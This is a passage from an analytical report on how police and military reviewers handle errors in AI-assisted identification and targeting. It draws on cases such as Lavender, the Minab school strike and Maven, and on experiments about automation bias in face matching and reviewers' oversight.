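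But in most of these arrests the delay had already happened and police had not used it to check, so a compulsory waiting period would have done little. The Utah researchers similarly argue that a timer for judges would make officers wait longer for a decision but might not make anyone read more. A rule specifying what must be checked could do more. David Rocah, a lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland, blames Kimberlee Williams's arrest on the state's unwillingness to specify what investigation must follow a match.

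### More review where more is at stake

An agency that cannot examine every assessment closely can give more time to those that could lead to a forced entry. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 assessments a day could do so. If the 20 reviewers devoted half of their time to those, they would have 29 minutes for each, and about a minute and a half for each of the other 9,500. A minute and a half may be enough to decide whether an officer should look up a record, but it is far too little to decide on an arrest.

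The level of review should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm a delay would do. If it depended only on the machine's confidence score, a high-scoring match to the wrong person would get the least review.

The Utah researchers suggest that states could require a police chief or prosecutor to review the most dangerous warrants before they reach a judge, or have a panel of magistrates decide them. By these they mean no-knock warrants, which let officers enter a home without announcing themselves. A judge reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes, including the one for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, Kentucky, where police shot her dead in March 2020. That is an average of less than two and a half minutes each, which is less time than the typical warrant gets in Utah.

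For routine warrants, the researchers propose random audits, with other judges re-examining a sample of decisions. The audits would delay nobody and would give judges the feedback they now lack. One of the researchers, Miguel de Figueiredo, told Proof Over Precedent that Kentucky has since set up specialist warrant courts and, he thinks, random audits. In 2019, Utah campaigners proposed that judges mark or write down the passages that establish probable cause. This would take a little time on every warrant, but a judge could hardly do it without reading the application.

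The weak point of any graded system is the person who assigns the grade, because an officer who wants a quick answer has a reason to call the case urgent. Agencies can discourage this by making officers record why the case could not wait, and by having someone outside the team review each urgent case the next day. If urgent cases are as rare as they should be, this will take little staff time.

### Expiry dates

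A review can go out of date too. If 10% of people move each year, an address that was correct when recorded has about a 95% chance of still being correct after six months, and about 48% after seven years, the age of Weller's licence record. With an expiry date, somebody would have to check the address again before officers relied on it, but the agency would not have to delete the record.

Federal officers in the United States generally have 14 days to carry out a search warrant, but an arrest warrant usually has no expiry date. In *Sgro v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court held that the facts behind a warrant must be recent enough to justify it when the judge issues it. A judge can apply that rule to a database record only if the affidavit gives the record's date.

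Different kinds of information need different time limits. A photograph of an adult can be useful for years, an address perhaps for months, and a phone's location for minutes. At Kenwood, the principal passed on the gun alert 13 minutes after the software had sent it, though the safety staff had cancelled it. If alerts had expired after ten minutes unless the safety staff renewed them, the dispatcher would have had a reason to call those staff. The dispatcher would have to call about an expired alert rather than ignore it, because a real gunman could still be in the building after ten minutes.

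### Starting with steps that police can undo

Police often have options between a raid and doing nothing, such as watching an address for a morning, phoning the suspect or knocking on the door. If the assessment is wrong, a knock does far less harm than a forced entry, and whatever officers learn from it can serve as the review. In the search near Seoul over the threat to Anthropic, police sent ordinary officers to the door and kept a tactical unit on standby.

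The main objection to a warning is that it gives a guilty person time to flee, destroy evidence or pick up a gun. These are the usual reasons for no-knock warrants, and they are sometimes good ones. A phone call to a suspected kidnapper, for example, could be disastrous. But surprise is dangerous for officers too, since people woken by a breaking door may take them for burglars. *Unwarranted Warrants* cites New York Times figures showing that at least 81 civilians and 13 officers died in forced-entry raids in the United States between 2010 and 2016.

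Evidence that a suspect could destroy also matters less when police already have what they need. A bank that has kept its security footage will still have it after a detective phones the customer. For an old fraud or shop theft, the most likely harm from a call is that the suspect runs away, and police can reduce that risk by watching the home first.

Steps that police can undo still have drawbacks. Surveillance takes up officers' time and invades the privacy of people who may have done nothing, and repeated visits can become harassment, as they did in Pasco County. A call or visit works as a check only if police are willing to change their plan in response to what they hear. The detective who phoned Robert Dillon eight months before his arrest allegedly heard him deny everything and went ahead anyway.

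## Military targeting at high speed

Armed forces have to catch any mistake in a target list before they fire a missile at a building. They cannot send two officers to knock on the door first, as police can when they doubt an address.

### How a target gets approved

US forces plan most attacks on buildings in advance and keep a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. An analyst nominates a target and opens a file that gives its location, its function and the evidence for both. Other intelligence staff vet the target by checking whether the evidence supports the description. Lawyers and planners then validate it by considering whether an attack would be lawful, follow the rules of engagement and help the campaign. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it could kill, and a commander decides whether to approve the attack. When a target such as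 a missile launcher on a road appears unexpectedly, staff and commanders may have to complete all these steps in minutes.

Vetting is the step most likely to catch a wrong assessment, because the people who review a target later tend to accept its description. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters will consider whether bombing it would be lawful, but may not check that the description is correct.

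Under the customary laws of war, as Human Rights Watch (2026) summarises them, an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, and otherwise cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so planners with weeks to prepare must do more than a crew under fire. The rule sets no minimum review time or number of reviewers, and Directive 3000.09 adds no such minimum for software that only recommends targets. Whether a mistaken strike breaks the rule depends on what the attackers could reasonably have found out beforehand.

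### Phones in Afghanistan

US forces in Afghanistan often located people by tracking phones. The Intercept reported in February 2014, citing leaked documents and a former drone operator, that the National Security Agency located SIM cards and handsets for night raids and air strikes, and that nobody necessarily confirmed who was carrying them. On a raid, unlike in an air strike, soldiers could at least look at the man they had found.

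On 2 September 2010 US aircraft attacked a convoy of cars in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. The US military said it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of the province. Local people said the dead had been campaigning in a parliamentary election, and that the man the military had taken for Amin was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who was helping a relative's campaign.

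Kate Clark investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, in *The Takhar Attack* (2011). Officers from the special forces unit told her that analysts had mapped Amin's phone contacts. They came to believe that Amin had taken over a SIM card in Kabul that he had previously called. The man using it called himself Zabet Amanullah, which they took for an alias. But Zabet Amanullah was a real person who lived openly in Kabul, and Clark had interviewed him in 2008. In March 2011 Michael Semple, an expert on the Taliban, interviewed Amin, who was alive in Pakistan.

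The US military officers disagreed, insisting that the two names belonged to one man. They told Clark that they had been targeting the phones, not a name. General David Petraeus, who then commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, told the American television programme Frontline that days of continuous surveillance and other intelligence had left no doubt about who the man was.

Days of surveillance could confirm that the same man kept the phone, but not whether he was Amin using an alias or Amanullah using his own name. The analysts needed to know whether a real Amanullah existed, and many people in Kabul could have told them. Amanullah's past may explain why an insurgent had his number.

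### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. According to the officers, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct, after which the army let officers rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

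If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The officers said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

The Israeli military denied the main claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

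The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. In a recording that The Guardian reported on in April 2024, he described using machine learning to find Hamas missile commanders during fighting in 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. The talk is good evidence that the military had such tools, but it predates the Gaza war and so cannot show how carefully officers checked such tools' results during that war.

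Two American newspapers published their own investigations in December 2024. The New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Washington Post reported that officers had once needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Both articles support +972's account of looser rules, but not specifically its claim that checks took seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, think that claim was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

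These accounts may be compatible, because an officer who needs only one supporting report can finish in 20 seconds if it is already in the file. The 20-second figure is what one anonymous officer says he took, and outsiders would need time stamps like Utah's to learn how common that was. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who set the threshold made the most important human judgement, because they decided in advance roughly how many wrong names would get through.

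### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, during school hours. In September, Bloomberg published an account of how the school became a target. It drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials, including people involved in a Pentagon inquiry whose findings were still unpublished in late October. Unless otherwise attributed, the details below come from Bloomberg's account as relayed by The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper.

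The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The main US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

A US analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database, so the classification stayed the same. In a July 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. Bloomberg's sources describe only a note about alterations to the site. An analyst could report a new wall, for example, without realising that the building was a school.

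The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the school's playground already being visible in 2018, and the published accounts do not explain why the officials missed it. They could also have looked for the school online, since a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found that it had its own website and was active on social media. Software would provide real corroboration if it compared target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sent any anomalies to a person, which some targeting experts want, according to The Decoder.

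### Days to approve a thousand targets

After negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that such work had previously taken weeks or months. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if 99% of the records behind a list of 1,000 targets were accurate, about ten targets would be wrong.

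Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, when there is no time to plan. Planners have a reason to hit many targets at once in a surprise attack, since missile launchers and commanders may move once the bombing starts. But a building can't move, so if the planners had no recent evidence of what this one was for, they could have left it off the first day's list and looked again.

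The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess possible harm to civilians by roughly 90%. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military, draw up no-strike lists and suggest smaller weapons, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, Bloomberg's sources say the team shrank from ten people to one. Defense One (2026) also reports that one person was left, but says the team started with 16 and the command had asked to keep at least nine.

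No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require one to. Former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the casualties in Iran. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days, but with years to work on a no-strike list, they might have found the school, which had a website.

### What Maven did

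The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff find, rank and approve targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Central Command said in 2024 that machine learning from Project Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in the Middle East. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

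The Minab site was entered into Maven with its outdated label, and Maven recommended it as one of the first day's targets. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders still had to review it. Investigators found that they remained highly confident throughout that it was an IRGC facility. They all relied on the same label, so their reviews were not independent.

Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, though Berliner Zeitung reports that it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir does not consider its responsibility. Palantir has since reportedly added functions that re-examine the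 intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. They say that databases showed warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The staff who trusted Maven and the commanders who overrode the alerts may have been different people using different software. If commanders did ignore warnings about old data, Palantir's new flags will help only when somebody has to resolve them before approving a target.

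### Whether people or AI were at fault

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because people had maintained the outdated data fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thought much the same. Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

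They are probably right about the data and the decision. No published evidence suggests that Maven launched the attack or invented the IRGC label, which was in the database years earlier. Maven's lower accuracy in identifying objects does not explain the strike either, because the error was in a record, not in how software read a picture. Pentagon figures published in 2024 put that accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts.

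The software still mattered. Without Maven, the label would have been just as wrong, but planners could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly, and might have left a minor site for later. The staff's misplaced trust in the system was also a human error, but it could not have happened without the system. Military Times also reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. It is not publicly known whether Claude handled the school's file. If it did, its justification would probably have started from the same wrong label that the lawyers were supposed to question.

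### What the UN mission found

In September 2026, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported on the strike. It examined satellite images, videos and munitions, and interviewed 73 people for its report, which also covers Iran's violent crackdown on protesters. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes its finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile. The first missile hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

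The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission believed the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It did not conclude that anyone knew the building was a school.

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts support different conclusions about recklessness. Reviewers who were sincerely confident in the IRGC label may have been careless, but it is harder to say that they knew of a substantial risk. Commanders who dismissed warnings that their intelligence was badly outdated come much closer to recklessness. Without American help, the mission had to infer what the planners knew. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders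 Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

The mission also said the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, and had not sufficiently verified it. This explanation differs from the old database label, though they could both be true. A report that a commander is inside a building sounds more credible if the database already lists the building as military. Such a report would also give planners reason both to hurry and to check for civilians.

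The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school intentionally, and in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. He acknowledged that old intelligence might have played a part. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the inquiry's findings until after the November elections.

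### How many people died

Published death tolls for the school range from 156 to 182. EconoTimes reports the UN mission's count and a figure from a July UN letter, which cited information received and did not present the figure as final. Shalev reports the local prosecutor's count. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* includes state media's higher figures. About two dozen American senators used another toll in a July letter on the U.S. Senate website, which said the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

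| Whose figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN letter, July 2026 | At least 168 | Not given |
| US senators' letter, July 2026 | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

Some of the confusion probably comes from different uses of the number 168. State media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while other sources give 168 as the total number of deaths. The mission's figure of 157 is the best one to use for now, because it comes from a later investigation and is within one of the prosecutor's count.

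### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios reported that the military had used the model during the raid, not only to prepare for it.

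Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation. The reports did not establish what the model did. It might have summarised intercepted messages, which is routine office work, or helped to locate Maduro, which could have determined which buildings soldiers raided. The reports also did not show that it chose a target, controlled a weapon or made a mistake, or who checked its output.

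The raid on Maduro is a poor example of force that begins with a machine-generated assessment, even if a model helped to carry it out. The original accusation came from American prosecutors, not AI. They had indicted him in 2020, and he was one of the most recognisable people in Venezuela.

### What police can learn from strikes

Police cannot use military cases to work out how much evidence they need. The laws of war let armed forces attack enemy fighters for belonging to an enemy force, without a warrant or charge, and permit some civilian deaths if these are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If the IRGC label had been right, US forces could probably have bombed the building without knowing the name of anyone inside. American police need probable cause about a particular person or place, and may generally use deadly force only against a serious threat. A check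 that satisfies the laws of war could therefore fall far short of what an arrest requires.

A strike is also irreversible. Angela Lipps spent months in jail, but her bank records could still get her out. Police lose much of the ability to correct a mistake when they break down a door with guns drawn, because someone may die before explaining who they are.

These cases also do not show how often errors happen. Most of what is known about Lavender and Minab comes from anonymous officials describing secret records, while lawyers in the Oregon and Kentucky cases could obtain documents or question officers under oath. Few police forces approve 1,000 operations in a few days, so the closest civilian parallel to the Iran campaign is an immigration sweep with a daily arrest target.

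The most useful lesson for police is to record a correction in the database that contains the error. When officers broke down the door of Weller's old flat, his sister told them that he had moved out five years earlier. If they put that in their arrest report but nobody changes the address database, the next team to look for him will come to her door again.

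## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Weller's analyst had the camera image and plenty of time, and she could have reported nobody, but she still chose an innocent man. Psychologists have tested how often reviewers in her position miss a machine's mistakes and what helps them catch more.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as accepting a false match, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the system raised no alert. At Minab, some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, so they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

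In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants with an automated aid missed events that their instruments showed but the aid failed to announce. They also followed the aid's advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

People can also reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew disregarded the identification and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. In 2003 the crews of Patriot missile batteries made the opposite mistake by relying on automated settings that misidentified friendly aircraft, and three people died. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their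 machines might have helped in 2003 but would not have helped in 1988. Police can make both mistakes. For example, a detective who is sure of his suspect may ignore a search that correctly finds no match for that person.

### Why a better system can be harder to check

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who checks 50 matches a day sees about five errors a day if one match in ten is wrong, and she stays alert. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees about one error a month, after approving hundreds of correct matches in a row.

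The errors that remain may also be hard to catch. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) points out that people and algorithms may confuse the same faces. This means a lookalike who fools the software may well fool the reviewer too.

Trusting a good system is often sensible, which makes the problem harder to solve. Suppose software judges whether two photographs show the same person and is right about 99% of pairs, while a reviewer is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 pairs they would disagree on 206, and the software would be right on 198 of those. A reviewer who overruled the software in every disagreement would correct 8 errors and introduce 198. The 80% is realistic, because the average person gets 20% to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces wrong in standard tests, as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face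 Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports.

But a reviewer could ask for other evidence whenever she disagrees with the software, instead of obeying or overruling it. In this example, investigators would need to look into 206 pairs instead of 1,000, and those 206 would include 8 of the software's 10 errors.

### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, respond to advice. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either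 an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

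If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers trust a tool too much. However, the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The people in the "most background" group were not experts, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI fully correctly.

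In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken the earlier survey in 2022.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
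| Answers changed after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Answers changed after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

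The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and does not explain why they differ. In both, the cadets changed theirs about 40% less often than the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer in response to a well-tested adviser as to one in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

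The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. In that analysis, cadets switched in 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's.

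Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it did not reject any advice. If the researchers did count those rounds, the rates for following wrong advice are probably too low, because they include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch.

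The reason the cadets did better is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but they did not test this, and AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Skill at the task may have mattered more. The public got 52% of practice rounds right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should have accounted for this difference in skill, but five rounds are a crude measure of it.

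The experiment also had low stakes, since no lives were at risk and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. The cadets were students rather than serving officers, and they had not spent months watching the system produce correct results. The design could not measure errors of omission.

### People who check faces

Experiments on face matching are closer to what a police analyst does. Howard and colleagues recruited 376 adults in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Participants judged 12 difficult pairs of photographs. Two groups saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". One group was told the labels came from a computer, and the other that they came from another human. A third group saw no labels.

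When the photographs showed different people, participants wrongly accepted them as a match 19% of the time without a label, 25% if the label said "same" and 17% if it said "different". A "same" label made participants accept a match on less resemblance, but the labels did not make them worse at telling faces apart. They followed human and computer labels equally, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. When Weller's analyst told her colleague which face she had picked, she may therefore have influenced him as much as software would have.

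Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports three experiments in which accuracy fell whenever a pair of faces was wrongly labelled. Hua and colleagues note that people followed such labels even after being told to ignore them.

Reviewers can miss a system's errors even when the faces are easy to match. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people a simulated facial recognition system that was wrong only about pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly on their own. Participants often failed to correct those errors and overruled many correct decisions. They did better with the system's help than before, but never as well as the system alone.

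Time pressure makes people rely on the machine more. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system improved their accuracy at every time limit, and most at 2 seconds. But when it was wrong, it made them less accurate at every time limit.

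Each participant saw only six wrong verdicts. The faces had disappeared from the screen by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could not look again, whereas a police analyst usually can. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

Reviewers who are good at recognising faces may still be swayed by someone else's verdict. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people videos resembling security footage, some with the supposed verdict of someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. The verdicts influenced participants' decisions regardless of their own ability. But only one participant qualified as a "super-recogniser", so the experiment provides little evidence about the specialists some police forces employ.

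Most of these participants were members of the public, and there is much less evidence about police officers. Computer Weekly describes a 2019 review by the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of London police trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. They observed a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach the people the system flagged. Staff rejected 16 of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray assessed, so the staff's review was more than a formality. Staff judged the other 26 credible enough to act on, and officers managed to stop 22 of those people, but 14 of the 22 turned out to be the wrong person.

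### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks results like these undermine most laws on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise automated tools. He argues that people mostly cannot do this job, so the policies offer little protection, but they make flawed tools easier for agencies to adopt because a human reviewer makes a tool seem safe. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that reviewer instead of on the people who chose the tool.

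A city might refuse to buy software that sends officers to the wrong home in one case out of ten, but agree once the police promise that an officer will check each address. If the officers catch a fifth of the errors and reject no correct addresses, about 8% of the raids they approve will still be at the wrong home.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. Green does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and let the software decide.

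The main reply is that training and better design can improve reviewers' performance. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and people who check faces usually do better with a system's help than without it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that one study achieved perfect accuracy by combining a professional examiner's judgement with an algorithm's.

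These results support ordinary oversight less than they first appear to. A person may do better with a machine's help simply by copying its answers, in which case she will not catch its mistakes. The perfect score came from mathematically combining the separate judgements of the examiner and the algorithm, not from asking the examiner to approve the algorithm's answer. The evidence on training is mixed. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies of face-comparison courses, which found no overall improvement. In half of the studies, trained participants did worse than untrained ones.

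Green is probably right about rules that require human review without saying how well it must work. The reply supports specific designs that an agency has tested, which his proposal would allow. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the tool out of use, but police may answer that they would then also lose correct leads. His position is stronger for tools that can lead to a forced entry, because police can run a trial in which analysts review real searches but no one acts on the results.

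### Judging before seeing the answer

Many participants at West Point and in the time pressure experiment switched to wrong answers even though they had formed their own view first. Forming a view first does at least give reviewers something to compare with the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests showing the system's answer only after a first decision, or only when the reviewer asks. It also suggests sending people only the cases the system is uncertain about. That would be risky before a raid, because nobody would check a confident match to the wrong person.

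Recording the reviewer's first judgement is also useful even if she defers to the machine. If she changes her mind after seeing the system's answer, a supervisor can see the change and ask why.

A face search complicates this, because the software chooses the candidates before the analyst sees them. She can still write down what is distinctive about the face on camera before she opens the list. Curley and colleagues similarly recommend that examiners describe the crime scene evidence first and record any later changes. An analyst who has noted that the robber has no visible scar will find it harder to overlook a scar on a candidate.

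### Hiding the score and the suspect's record

The evidence for hiding information is somewhat better. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a suspect with three presumably innocent candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how closely each face resembled the suspect on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average ratings followed the scores, at 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2. But the scores did not affect whom they identified as the culprit.

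In a second task, biographical details influenced which candidate participants chose. One candidate was said to have convictions for similar crimes, another to have been in prison at the time of the crime and a third to have served in the military. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran. The first task used White faces and the second Black faces, so it is unclear whether biographical details are more persuasive than numbers. Only 14% of participants passed a check on what they had just read, so many were paying little attention, and some may have missed that the prisoner had an alibi.

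A study of working fingerprint examiners, recounted by Stewart and Kukucka, suggests that the order of candidates also affects examiners' decisions. Researchers shuffled the results of database searches before the examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match.

An analysis centre could shuffle the faces and hide scores and criminal records until the analyst has recorded her decision. Telling her to ignore this information would be easier but probably would not work. In *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, people who had just seen two matching names were more likely to accept the faces as a match, even after being told not to rely on the names. The score should still be in the file, because the detective and the judge need it to assess the lead.

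### Several candidates or one

It is less clear how many faces an analyst should see at a time. Stewart and Kukucka recommend one, because research on eyewitnesses suggests that people who see a whole line-up tend to choose whoever looks most like the culprit. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, found the opposite for face searches. They gave 180 people without police training ten lists of 50 faces, modelled on the output of the Italian police system. When the target was not on the list, participants made fewer false identifications when they saw several faces at once than when they saw four or one at a time.

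Both recommendations are tentative. The Italian participants had five seconds to memorise the target, although they could later bring up the picture beside a candidate. Each of the nine versions of the experiment had only 20 people. Eyewitnesses rely on memory alone, so research on them may not apply to analysts who can keep both pictures on the screen. A police force could settle the question for its own system by testing its analysts with both layouts, including searches in which the culprit is missing.

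### Planting errors and asking for reasons

Every face that a face search returns is a possible suspect, which makes the results like "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", a phrase Stewart and Kukucka quote. They propose adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If an analyst chose one, the centre would know she had made a mistake. Airports already test staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage.

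Stewart and Kukucka did not test planting errors, so its effect on analysts is unknown. It could make errors common enough to keep analysts alert, and it would measure how many they catch. The centre would need to plant many errors, because an analyst who caught 12 out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. It would also need a reliable way to remove planted faces before a name reached a detective.

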